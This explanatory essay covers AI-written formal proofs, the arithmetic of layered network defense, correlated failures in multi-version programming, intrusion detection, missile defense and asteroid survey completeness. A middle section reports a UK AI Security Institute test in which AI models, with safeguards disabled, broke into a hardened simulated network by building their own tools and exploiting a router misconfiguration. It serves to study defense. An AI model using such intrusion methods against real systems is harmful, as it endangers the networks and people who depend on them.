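By September, AI agents had verified a whole kernel. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes their proof for xv6, a small kernel used for teaching. The proof has 1.6 million lines for 6,657 lines of code. That is about 240 lines of proof per line of code, compared with 23 for seL4, partly because the xv6 proof covers the individual instructions that the processor runs. The researchers did not have to read the proof, because a program checked it.

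In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Claude turned the libraries' existing fuzzing tests into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could try only a tiny share of them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

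Proofs suit AI because a checker can reject bad ones. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a model writes nonsense, since the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again. This partly answers Saghir's argument that defending programs lack clear feedback. A defending program that must supply a proof gets clear feedback, but only on whether it has proved the stated claim.

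People still have to decide what that claim should be. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes writing specifications and choosing the right models and assumptions. Anthropic's theorems, for example, establish that a library will not crash, misuse memory or fail one of its built-in checks, but a library that always returned the wrong answer could satisfy them. *Pre-QED* (2026) questions whether fuzzing tests make good specifications at all, and lists what else must be right in such a project: the model of the processor and operating system, the proof checker, and the computer that runs the checker.

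Models of hardware can contain mistakes too. While verifying xv6, the researchers found 11 bugs in the kernel and one in the mathematical processor model on which their proof relied.

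## A layered network facing many attackers

The seL4 proof covers a few thousand lines of code. A company network contains laptops, servers, programs from dozens of suppliers, and employees who open email attachments. Nobody can prove that every attack on such a network will fail, so companies use what security engineers call defense in depth, putting several defenses in an attacker's way, such as passwords, firewalls, virus scanners, and limits on what each account may do.

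Layers change what the attacker has to show. With n layers, the attacker's claim becomes

∃x: x beats layer 1, and x beats layer 2, and so on up to layer n.

The defender claims that for every attack, at least one layer stops it. Every layer can miss some attacks, as long as no attack gets past all of them.

### How layers multiply

In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2026) asks how many layers a network would need if AI let attackers launch enormous numbers of attacks. AI could also make each attack different. Worms, programs that spread by copying themselves, already attack on a large scale, but every copy does the same thing, so a network that stops one copy usually stops them all.

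Suppose each layer fails against a given attack with probability p, independently of the others. The attack gets through all n layers with probability pⁿ. If N attackers make independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ.

Lohn considers weak layers that each fail 43 percent of the time, and a defender who will accept a 0.1 percent chance of a breach.

| Layers | Chance that a single attack gets through | Attacks the network can withstand |
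|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 4,600 | about 5 |
| 20 | 1 in 21 million | about 21,000 |
| 30 | 1 in 99 billion | about 100 million |

Each layer the defender adds lets the network withstand 2.3 times as many attacks, so the attacker has to make 2.3 times as many attempts to keep up. This assumes that all layers are equally strong, which is cautious because unequal layers with the same average failure rate let fewer attacks through. For example, two layers that each fail 43 percent of the time let through 18 percent of attacks, while two that fail 10 and 76 percent of the time let through only 8 percent.

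Thirty layers may be more than a company can tolerate, because each one can slow work, annoy users and cost money. Some targets have very few layers. An attack on a public website, for example, may face only a firewall and a check on what visitors type.

The same arithmetic helps attackers who become more skilled rather than more numerous. If an attacker becomes twice as likely to beat each of twenty layers, the chance of beating all of them rises by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. One attack in twenty then gets through, up from one in 21 million.

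### Layers that only delay

Lohn's second version assumes that every layer will eventually fail. Each layer only delays the intruder, which gives the defender time to discover and end the intrusion. If the defender discovers intruders at rate λ and each layer takes time τ to beat, an intruder gets through all n layers undiscovered with probability e^(−λτn).

Suppose each layer takes a day to beat, and the defender discovers intruders at an average rate of one a day for each intruder present. An intruder then has a 37 percent chance of getting through one layer unseen, a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through ten, and a 1 in 485 million chance of getting through twenty.

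If AI doubles the speed of both sides, these chances stay the same. Faster attackers can make more attempts in a year, but one extra layer offsets 2.7 times as many attempts. A speedup matters much more if only one side gets it. An attacker who beats each layer in half a day has a 1 in 148 chance of getting through ten layers, and the defender needs twenty layers to restore the original protection.

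Lohn doubts that AI will speed up every kind of attack. Software already scans networks automatically, and an attacker who sends a fraudulent email still has to wait for somebody to open it. Defenders can also slow attacks down, for example by locking an account after several wrong passwords or requiring a person to approve risky actions.

### Attackers who learn

So far, each attempt has started from scratch. In practice, an attacker who has stolen a password can use it again the next day, so Lohn's third version assumes that once an attacker beats a layer, that layer stays broken for that attacker until the defender notices and repairs it.

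If a network has twenty layers (n) that each fail 43 percent of the time (p), attackers who learn nothing need about 15 million attempts for an even chance of success. An attacker who learns can expect to fail only n(1 − p)/p times, or about 27, before getting through all twenty, so the network is safe only if the defender catches that attacker first.

Lohn gives an example with 100,000 attackers and 15 layers. An attempt on a layer succeeds 5 percent of the time, and the defender notices 5 percent of failed attempts. On average, an attacker fails 19 times at each layer, or 285 times in all. The chance of going unnoticed 285 times is 0.95²⁸⁵, about 1 in 2.2 million. Lohn concludes that the chance of at least one breach is below 5 percent.

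That figure is far too low, because it assumes that every attacker fails the average number of times. Some are lucky and fail much less often, and these are the most likely to get through. At each layer, an attempt is about as likely to succeed as to give the attacker away, so the attacker has a 51 percent chance of beating the layer before the defender notices. The chance of beating fifteen layers in a row is about 1 in 22,000, so four or five of the 100,000 attackers should succeed, and the chance of at least one breach is about 99 percent.

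Lohn's broader conclusion still holds after the correction, since 22 layers would bring the chance of a breach back below 5 percent. But better detection helps less than Lohn calculates. With 15 layers, doubling the detection rate lowers the chance to about 1 percent, while Lohn gives 1 in 100 million.

### One trick that beats every layer

All these calculations assume that the layers fail independently, but one fault or trick can defeat several layers at once, which is called a common-cause failure. For example, an attacker with an administrator's password may be able to get past the login page, change the firewall's rules and switch off the virus scanner.

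With twenty layers and 21,000 attackers who learn nothing from their failures, the network has a 0.1 percent chance of a breach. If each attack also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using a trick that beats every layer, the chance of a breach rises to about 88 percent. Adding a thousand layers would leave it at about 88 percent, because the trick beats those too. For the chance of a breach to stay at 0.1 percent, the network could face no more than ten attacks, however many layers it has.

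The figure of 1 in 10,000 is invented, and nobody knows the true figure for any real network. But the calculation shows when extra layers stop being worth their cost. With ten layers, an attack is more likely to beat them one by one than to use the trick. With eleven or more, the trick is the bigger danger, and the defender gains more by looking for causes of failure that the layers share than by adding another layer.

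Attackers often get in with stolen passwords. In the summer of 2026, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real companies' systems during security tests. Most got in by simple means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Security layers that run on one computer share its kernel, so a kernel flaw can disable several at once.

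### Do independent programmers make independent mistakes?

Engineers once hoped to get independent layers by having several teams write the same program separately. The computer would run all the versions and accept the majority answer. If three versions each failed independently once in a thousand runs, two would fail together only about three times in a million. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the wing flaps and slats on its A310.

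Knight and Leveson tested this hope in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities worked separately to write programs from the same written requirements for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same mistakes everywhere. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 finished programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

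Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9 percent of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed on the same input about 127 times. But this happened 1,255 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), and on some inputs eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working separately tend to have trouble with the same parts of a problem. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

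*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems from five companies. The systems wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 passed the acceptance test. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 6 joint failures among those in Pascal, 57 in Python and 6 in Rust. The actual numbers were 426, 424 and 424. Using different companies' models and different languages did not make the mistakes independent.

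Layers in a network should be more independent than the programs Knight and Leveson tested, since a password check and a virus scanner do different jobs. Several versions of a program can also be worth having even if they sometimes fail together, as Hatton found in later work that Ron and colleagues cite. But Knight and Leveson chose their inputs at random, and only about one in 800 made two or more programs fail, whereas an adversary would look for those inputs and use only them.

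### The intruder's dilemma

An intruder who gets through the layers usually has more to do. They may have to explore the network, take over more accounts, find the valuable files and copy them out, all without anybody noticing. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, points out that the defender then needs to detect only one sign of the intruder's presence. Pavlovic later made the same point, and David Bianco, another security specialist, calls it the "attacker's dilemma".

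The intruder now needs a universal claim to be true, that every step goes unnoticed, while the defender needs to notice only one step. By the arithmetic of the Brighton statement, if the defender has a 5 percent chance of noticing each step, an intruder who takes fifty steps has only about an 8 percent chance of staying hidden.

Bejtlich expects larger intrusions to be easier to discover because they involve more steps on more computers. An intruder can lower the risk of discovery by leaving sooner and taking less. TaoSecurity's *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009) accepts that short, small intrusions are harder to detect, but counts this as a success for the defender, who loses less. That is true when a thief wants a company's whole archive, but not when the target is a private key, which fits in a few thousand bytes and lets the thief forge signatures long after leaving.

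Gaynor argues more generally, in *The worst truism in information security*, that defenders don't have to remove every flaw. They win if finding a flaw and using it undetected isn't worth it to an attacker. Monitoring helps by forcing an intruder to work more slowly and with more skill, or risk losing everything to one mistake. But Gaynor warns that a defender who overestimates the monitoring, or underestimates how much an attacker wants the prize, can conclude that a system is secure when its attackers know it isn't.

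### False alarms

The defender must also recognize signs of intrusion among many harmless events. Suppose a network records a million events a day, ten of them caused by an intruder, and a detector flags 90 percent of the intruder's events and 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. Even with this low false-alarm rate, the detector produces about 1,000 false alarms a day and 9 genuine ones, so fewer than 1 percent of its alarms are genuine.

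If the security staff have time to investigate 50 randomly chosen alarms a day, they have about a 37 percent chance of reaching at least one of the nine genuine alarms. An intruder who needs only a day will probably escape. If the intruder stays for a week, the chance that staff investigate at least one genuine alarm rises to about 96 percent. False alarms therefore weaken the intruder's dilemma, especially for quick attacks, but don't remove it.

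The staff can make the detector less sensitive, but then it misses more of the intruder's events. Some detectors look only for signs of known attacks, which keeps false alarms down, but an attacker can often get past them by changing a few details. Lohn suggests that AI could investigate many more alarms than people can, which would let defenders use more sensitive detectors.

Responding to an alarm carries its own risk. According to Martin, Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that an attacker may lose nothing when an attack fails, but a defender works on systems that people are using. A bad update or firewall rule can shut down the business as thoroughly as an intruder could. Chismon adds, as Saghir does, that defensive programs often lack clear feedback. A person therefore has to approve the defender's actions, and Chismon concludes that defenders cannot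 yet use AI as freely as attackers do.

This weakens one of Lohn's assumptions. If attackers use AI at every step but defenders have to wait for a person, attackers will speed up more than defenders, and defenders will need more layers to stay in the same position.

### Defending after the attack

A defender who discovers an attack learns which route the attacker used. Barth and colleagues (2010) prove in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* that waiting for this information can work almost as well as protecting every route in advance, though many security engineers consider waiting a mistake.

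Barth and colleagues model a defender who divides a fixed budget among the routes into a system. Spending more on a route makes it more expensive to attack, and the defender moves some of the budget toward each route that an attacker uses. They compare this reactive defender with one who chooses the best fixed division at the start. The attacker's average profit is higher against the reactive defender, but the difference shrinks toward zero as the number of attacks grows. This holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defender will react.

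The defender must not overreact to the latest attack. Suppose a burglar alternates between a shop's two doors. If the owner responds to each burglary by moving the whole security budget to the door just used, the budget will always protect the wrong door. Moving only a little each time keeps the budget split about equally, which is the best fixed choice against this burglar.

A reactive defender can do well without ruling out every threat, because a route that nobody attacks does no harm. But the result is about average losses over many attacks, so it applies only to a defender who can survive the early ones. It would be little help to a government that lost all its secrets in the first theft.

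### Zero Energy

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which describes an attack on a carefully layered network. AISI's earlier test networks had contained a weak route for the models to find. This one was harder and had no deliberately built way in.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. AISI spent five months building and securing it with a security firm, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The network had separate account systems for office work, administration and research. It encrypted or signed its internal traffic, reserved a computer for administrators and ran automatic protection on its machines. An AI model started with a connection to the network but no account, and had to obtain the scrambled password of the research system's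 chief administrator.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took a little over 5 hours and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer.

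Besides trying known attacks, the models formed hypotheses about how the defenses worked, ran experiments, and built their own tools, so they fit Lohn's third version, in which attackers learn. In that version, a patient attacker eventually gets through any number of layers if there is no chance of detection.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that Zero Energy had no security team and that neither people nor AI systems responded to incidents. A model could set off alarms for 15 hours without consequence. AISI had said in July that its test networks lacked active defenders and did not penalize models for triggering alerts. The result is therefore strong evidence that good layers alone do not stop the best models, but it provides almost no evidence about whether those models could stay hidden.

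The test also accidentally produced a common-cause failure. One wrong router setting let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. This happened even though security specialists had designed and reviewed the network.

Other conditions also favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking and one of the Windows protections for passwords, and the software lacked the latest security fixes. But Zero Energy had no employees for the models to deceive and none of the old, forgotten equipment that many companies have. It also had no cloud services, which most companies now use, so it is hard to say whether a typical network would be easier or harder to attack.

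At $168 each, 100,000 runs would cost about $17 million, which many governments could afford. So far, criminals have not needed anything as sophisticated. The NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none of the weaknesses the attacks exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

### Missile defense

Interceptors fired at a missile resemble the layers of a network, since the missile must get past all of them. But a firewall can block a million attacks, while an interceptor can be used only once, so every additional missile leaves fewer interceptors for each of the others.

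Garfinkel and Dafoe use a standard formula for the number of missiles that should hit a ship. If the attacker fires A missiles, the defender divides D interceptors equally among them, each interceptor destroys its target with probability P, and a missile that survives hits the ship with probability Q, the expected number of hits is

Q · A · (1 − P)^(D/A).

If P is 70 percent and every surviving missile hits, 10 interceptors against 5 missiles allow 0.45 hits on average. To keep the average below that level against 50 missiles, the defender needs four interceptors for each missile, or 200 in all. Against 500 missiles, the defender needs six for each, or 3,000. That is 300 times as many interceptors as the defender used against 5 missiles, for an attack 100 times as large. In Lohn's first version, by contrast, a network that faces 100 times as many attacks needs only five or six more layers.

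A ship can carry only so many interceptors, and they would interfere with one another well before reaching saturation, so Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that more spending by both sides would ever favor the defender.

Garfinkel and Dafoe think saturation is more plausible in a battle between swarms of drones. Defending drones could hover around a target, coordinate their movements and destroy several attackers one after another, so the defender would not use up a drone on every attacker. They consider it plausible, but far from certain, that very large swarms would eventually favor defense.

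## Near-Earth asteroids: surveying a natural threat class

Because nobody aims asteroids, defenders can find the dangerous ones in advance and calculate where each will go, which they cannot do with missiles. Astronomers search for near-Earth objects, the asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them within 195 million kilometers of the Sun. Earth orbits at about 150 million kilometers, so some of these objects cross its path.

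In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometer wide within ten years, because one that size could cause global damage. It reached this goal in about 2010 or 2011, according to *The Near-Earth Object Surveyor Mission* (Mainzer, Masiero and colleagues, 2023). By then Congress had set a harder goal, in a 2005 law requiring NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects wider than 140 meters by 2020. An object of that size would strike with the energy of about 200 megatons of TNT, enough to devastate a region.

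NASA missed the 2020 deadline by a wide margin. Rubin Observatory (2021) quotes a 2010 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which called the date unrealistic because the government had not yet funded the search. *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons*, a paper from November 2026, gives these estimates of completeness:

| Width of asteroid | Share found |
|---|---|
| About 1 km | 95% |
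| 140 m to 1 km | 40% |
| 45 m to 140 m | 10% |

### Known objects and all objects

News reports often say that no known asteroid will hit Earth. That claim is

∀x: if x is in the catalog, x will miss Earth in the next hundred years.

The claim that people care about leaves out the catalog:

∀x: x will miss Earth in the next hundred years.

Astronomers can check the claim about the catalog one asteroid at a time. According to *Asteroid Watch*, a site run by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, they compute an orbit by finding the ellipse that best fits all the observations. The orbit works much like a certificate, because anyone with the observations can repeat the calculation without repeating the search.

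The catalog held 43,227 near-Earth asteroids at the start of December 2026, according to *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) from the European Space Agency's NEO Coordination Centre. Of these, 2,221 had some chance of hitting Earth, usually a very low one. For example, 2026 WM3 could hit Earth in 2045, but its rating of −3.5 on the Palermo scale means this is about 3,000 times less likely than a hit by some other object of at least that size before then.

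More measurements usually remove an asteroid from the risk list. In March 2021, astronomers bounced radar signals off Apophis, which will pass close to Earth in 2029. *Newsletter November 2026* (2026), from ESA's NEO Coordination Centre, reports that these radar measurements helped reduce the uncertainty in Apophis's position during the 2029 pass from hundreds of kilometers to a few. The improved orbit estimate ruled out every remaining impact scenario, including one in 2068.

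Some entries in the catalog are much less useful. As of mid-2023, astronomers had observed almost half of the known near-Earth asteroids for less than a week, which is too short to predict reliably where to look for them again.

### Estimating how many are unseen

To say that a catalog is 95 percent complete, astronomers need to estimate how many asteroids it is missing. The simplest method is capture–recapture, which compares two lists and can also give a rough count of undetected software flaws.

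Suppose telescope A finds 800 asteroids of a certain size. Telescope B searches independently and finds 900, of which 720 are also on A's list. Telescope A therefore found 80 percent of B's asteroids, which suggests that there are 800/0.8, or 1,000, in all. In general, if the telescopes find a and b asteroids with m in common, the estimated total is

N = ab/m.

Together the telescopes found 800 + 900 − 720 = 980 asteroids, so about 20 are still unseen and the combined catalog is 98 percent complete.

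As with software flaws, the estimate is too low if both searches tend to miss the same asteroids. Suppose there are 1,000 bright asteroids and 1,000 dark ones, and each telescope finds 80 percent of the bright ones but only 10 percent of the dark ones. Each then finds 900 asteroids. They have 640 bright ones and 10 dark ones in common, so the formula gives a total of about 1,246. The combined catalog of 1,150 asteroids therefore looks 92 percent complete when it is actually 57.5 percent complete.

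Some asteroids reflect about 2 percent of the sunlight that falls on them and others about 60 percent. *Probing the Taxonomic Diversity of the Small Near-Earth Object Population* (2026) calculates that dark asteroids can stay too faint to detect for a much larger part of their orbits than bright ones, though it offers its figures only as a rough guide to this detection bias. Ground-based telescopes also mostly look away from the Sun, so different telescopes tend to miss the same asteroids, those that spend most of their time inside Earth's orbit.

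Astronomers correct for this by simulating the search. They create a large model population of asteroids with realistic orbits, sizes and brightnesses, then calculate which ones the real telescopes would have found, given where those telescopes pointed and how faint an object they could detect. If the simulated discoveries do not match the real ones, they adjust the model. In the example, a simulation would show that each telescope finds 80 percent of bright asteroids and 10 percent of dark ones. From a list of 800 bright and 100 dark asteroids, astronomers would then correctly infer that there are 1,000 of each.

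The simulation needs an accurate figure for how often a telescope notices an asteroid in its view, which can be tested on known asteroids. *Search for L4 Earth Trojan asteroids*, a 2026 paper about asteroids that share Earth's orbit and travel ahead of it, describes a test in which researchers ran their detection software without giving it the positions of known asteroids, then counted how many it found. Their search found no L4 Earth Trojans, but it still gave an upper limit on how many there are. For example, if a search has a 30 percent chance of finding any given asteroid and there are ten of them, it would find none only about 3 percent of the time, so finding none is good evidence that there are fewer than ten.

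### How complete is the search?

For kilometer-wide asteroids, the record of discoveries supports the high estimate. Astronomers found 19 asteroids of about that size in 2011 and only 4 in 2022. Total discoveries of near-Earth asteroids rose from 897 to 3,189 a year over the same period, so less searching doesn't explain the drop, though it could explain the fall in Mozilla's monthly count of security fixes. The few large asteroids still undiscovered are mostly on orbits that make them hard to see.

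Estimates of the share of 140-meter objects already found vary more. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, compare three: 38 percent by Grav and colleagues, about 47 percent by Nesvorný and colleagues, and just over 55 percent by Harris and Chodas. With 10,502 such objects known in mid-2023, these percentages imply a total of 19,000 to 28,000.

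Much of the disagreement is about which asteroids to count. Visible-light telescopes measure brightness, and astronomers have often assumed that any object above a certain brightness is at least 140 meters wide. But an object at that threshold could be a shiny asteroid 75 meters wide or a very dark one 300 meters wide. Grav and colleagues allowed for dark asteroids, which lowers the estimated share of asteroids found. Nugent and colleagues add that astronomers have revised many of the brightness measurements, and that Grav and colleagues consider their own estimate consistent with Harris and Chodas's work.

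The newest published figures are close to Grav and colleagues' estimate. The November 2026 paper gives 40 percent for objects between 140 meters and a kilometer. *Early Data from NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory*, an April 2026 announcement from AURA, a group of universities that manages telescopes, also gives about 40 percent. Mainzer and colleagues estimate that about 450 objects of this size are discovered each year. If there are 25,000 in all, finding 90 percent of them would take about 28 more years at that rate, and longer if the remaining ones are harder to find.

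Nugent and colleagues think it unlikely that every survey has missed a whole class of asteroids. In 1958, Ernst Öpik estimated that objects more than 130 meters wide hit Earth about 4.6 times every 100,000 years. Two recent studies, using catalogs many times larger, put the rate for objects over 140 meters at 4 every 100,000 years. If astronomers had been missing a large population, the estimates should have risen as telescopes improved.

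That argument would not work for objects that no telescope has been able to see. Craters provide a better check, since a dark asteroid leaves as large a crater as a bright one. Mainzer and colleagues note that estimates of impact rates use craters on the Earth and Moon as well as telescope surveys. Nugent and colleagues make an exception for objects from other star systems, of which astronomers then knew only two. Such objects are probably rare, but surveys could be missing a class of them.

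### Two new searches

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile began a ten-year survey of the southern sky in June 2026. Its telescope will return to each point about 800 times, according to UW News' *Rubin Observatory begins landmark 10-year timelapse of night sky* (2026). In a month and a half of earlier trial observations, the observatory discovered more than 11,000 asteroids. Only 33 of these were near-Earth objects, the largest about 500 meters wide, and none threatens Earth.

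NASA's NEO Surveyor, a space telescope, will look for the heat that near-Earth objects give off instead of the sunlight they reflect, which makes dark asteroids almost as easy to find as bright ones. It will operate about 1.5 million kilometers from Earth, on the side toward the Sun, and search to within 45 degrees of the Sun, where telescopes on the ground have difficulty looking. In October, NASA (2026) was still working on the spacecraft's sunshade. Masiero, Mainzer and colleagues expect the telescope to be ready to launch in September 2027 (*NEO Surveyor*).

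Published forecasts of how many objects wider than 140 meters will be found range from 61 to more than 90 percent, partly because some cover all near-Earth objects and others only the hazardous ones. Hazardous objects, whose orbits come within 7.5 million kilometers of Earth's orbit, are easier to find.

| Forecast | Objects counted | Search | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin Observatory | All | Rubin alone, ten years | 61% |
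| Rubin Observatory | All | Improved Rubin survey, twelve years, plus other telescopes | 77% |
| Rubin Observatory | Hazardous | Improved Rubin survey, twelve years, plus other telescopes | 86% |
| Mainzer and colleagues | Hazardous | NEO Surveyor, five years | At least two-thirds |
| Masiero and colleagues | Hazardous | NEO Surveyor, ten to twelve years | Over 90% |

Based on a more recent simulation, Kurlander, Bernardinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield*, expect Rubin to find 72.4 percent of all near-Earth objects over 140 meters, and 91 percent of those over a kilometer, in ten years. Much of the increase from the earlier 61 percent is probably due to their newer model of the asteroid population and nearly final observing schedule. AURA's figure of around 70 percent is close to theirs.

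If Rubin finds 72 percent of the objects, NEO Surveyor finds two-thirds, and their misses are independent, together they will miss about 9 percent. They could miss fewer because, according to Masiero and colleagues, Rubin is most sensitive to objects outside Earth's orbit and NEO Surveyor to those along or inside it. But some asteroids will stay far from both telescopes throughout the search. If NEO Surveyor launches on time and takes ten to twelve years to find 90 percent of the hazardous objects, it will reach that level between 2037 and 2039, nearly two decades after Congress's deadline for all near-Earth objects of that size.

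### How much warning Rubin would give

An asteroid discovered a week before impact counts toward completeness, but nobody could deflect it in time. In *Assessing the Vera Rubin Observatory's Ability to Discover Asteroid Impactors*, Cheng, Scolnic and colleagues (2026) therefore simulated asteroids that hit Earth during Rubin's ten-year survey. They created 17,424 impactors by taking realistic asteroid orbits that come close to Earth's and shifting the timing so that each asteroid collides with Earth.

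| Width of impactor | Share found before impact | Median warning for those found |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 10.5% | 12 days |
| 20–50 m | 26.8% | 22 days |
| 50–140 m | 50.3% | 106 days |
| Over 140 m | 79.7% | 3.3 years |

The bottom row is based on only 59 impactors, of which Rubin found 47, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 68 to 88 percent. Rubin found only 39 percent of the impactors in that row more than a year before impact. Most of the large ones it missed did appear in its pictures. But its software identifies a moving object only if the object appears at least twice a night on three nights within 15 days, and Rubin did not return to those parts of the sky often enough.

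Kurlander and colleagues forecast 72.4 percent, but Cheng and colleagues quote that forecast as 53 percent. Neither figure is comparable with the 79.7 percent, which is the chance of detecting an object already on a collision course.

Deflection needs much more time than most of these warnings allow. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small moon of the asteroid Didymos, and changed its speed by about 3 millimeters per second. Images from the European spacecraft Hera, which arrived in November 2026, show that the crash left a crater across the full width of the 151-meter moon. A change of 3 millimeters per second moves an object about 95 kilometers in a year. A push along the direction of travel also changes how long each orbit takes, which roughly triples the effect over time. Even so, moving an asteroid by one Earth radius, or 6,400 kilometers, would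 take more than 20 years, which agrees with Mainzer and colleagues' estimate. A heavier spacecraft, or several of them, could shorten that time.

The simulated warning times understate the likely warning for an impact later in the century, because Cheng and colleagues considered only impacts during the survey and ignored discoveries by other telescopes. An asteroid due to hit in 2080 would probably pass within view many times before then.

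### From completeness to risk

Completeness can be converted into a probability of impact. Let f be the number of impacts expected each year from a class of objects, T the number of years, and C the share of the class that astronomers have found and shown to be harmless for that period. If the unseen objects are as likely to hit as the others, the remaining probability is about

f · T · (1 − C).

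Nugent and colleagues estimated f for objects over 140 meters by following five million simulated asteroids for 150 years. Three hit Earth, which gives each asteroid a 4-in-a-billion chance of impact per year, so a population of 22,800 would produce 9.1 impacts every 100,000 years. Because this estimate is based on only three impacts, the true rate could be several times higher or lower. The two recent estimates of 4 impacts every 100,000 years are compatible with this one.

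Over the next century, these rates give the following chances of at least one impact by an object over 140 meters that astronomers have not found:

| Share found | At 4 impacts per 100,000 years | At 9.1 impacts per 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 250 | 1 in 110 |
| 40% | 1 in 420 | 1 in 180 |
| 90% | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 1,100 |

Raising completeness from 40 to 90 percent would cut the residual risk to a sixth. The uncertainty about f changes the answer by a factor of about two, so the number of these objects still undetected remains the most important unknown.

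A search for asteroids protects people if it finds one that is going to hit Earth, and finds it early enough for somebody to deflect it or evacuate the area. Finding an asteroid that was always going to miss removes a reason for worry but does not make Earth any safer.

The order of the search also matters. Astronomers once estimated that asteroids over a kilometer wide posed about 90 percent of the total asteroid danger, because a single impact could kill so many people. Finding 95 percent of them therefore dealt with about 86 percent of the danger, even though they make up less than a twentieth of the asteroids over 140 meters wide.

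### Why a search works for asteroids

An asteroid's path depends almost entirely on gravity, so astronomers can calculate it decades ahead, but small errors accumulate. Earth moves by its own diameter in about seven minutes, so a prediction of a collision has to get the timing right to within a few minutes. An error of one second in an asteroid's orbital period grows to just under two minutes after a hundred orbits, while an error of ten seconds grows to 17 minutes, which is too much to tell a hit from a miss.

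A close pass by a planet magnifies these errors. Mainzer and colleagues write that for asteroids whose orbits come within 7.5 million kilometers of Earth's, nobody can rule out impacts more than 80 to 100 years away. Astronomers can therefore use the catalog to rule out impacts only for a limited period, and they have to keep observing to extend it.

The population also changes very slowly. Asteroids drift into near-Earth space from the belt between Mars and Jupiter over millions or tens of millions of years. If there are 25,000 objects over 140 meters and each stays for ten million years before it hits something or leaves, a new one arrives about once every 400 years. Mozilla, by contrast, adds new code to Firefox every two weeks.

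Asteroids do not change in response to the search. A dark asteroid is hard to see, but building a better telescope does not make it darker. If astronomers have found 95 percent of a class, the chance that one of the remaining 5 percent will hit Earth is low, roughly in proportion to their number.

### Comets and small asteroids

Long-period comets are an exception, because they spend most of their time too far away for any telescope to detect. They take more than 200 years to complete an orbit, and some take millions. Astronomers may discover one only a year or two before it reaches the inner solar system. In January 2013 they discovered Comet Siding Spring, which passed within about 140,000 kilometers of Mars 21 months later. A similar comet on course for Earth would leave far less time than a DART-style deflection requires.

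NASA's original goal for kilometer-wide objects did not include comets. The European newsletter for December reports only 125 near-Earth comets, compared with more than 43,000 asteroids. A complete list of the comets now near the Sun would give astronomers little information about those that will arrive in fifty years. Astronomers can estimate how often comets come close to Earth, and NEO Surveyor should improve that estimate, but they cannot rule out long-period comets one by one as they do asteroids. A defender would need to keep watching and have a spacecraft ready to launch.

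Small asteroids are too numerous and too faint to catalog soon. Kurlander and colleagues' model contains 6.1 million near-Earth objects at least ten meters wide, over a hundred times as many as astronomers have found of all sizes combined. An asteroid about 20 meters wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 with the energy of roughly 500,000 tons of TNT. Mainzer and colleagues estimate that an impact capable of damaging a city happens between once in a thousand years and several times a century.

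A short warning can be enough for an object of this size, because moving away from windows or leaving the area doesn't take decades of preparation. But Cheng and colleagues estimate that Rubin alone would give any warning for only about a quarter of impactors between 20 and 50 meters wide.

### Aiming an asteroid

The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that anyone who could push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one toward it. They argued that building a deflection system before it was needed might create a greater danger than it removed.

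Some arithmetic supports their worry, because near misses are much more common than hits. If we ignore Earth's gravity, about a hundred asteroids pass within ten Earth radii of its center for every one that hits. If an object over 140 meters hits once every 11,000 to 25,000 years, one passes within ten Earth radii about once every 110 to 250 years. Somebody who could deflect asteroids by that distance would therefore have about a hundred times as many chances to cause an impact as to prevent one.

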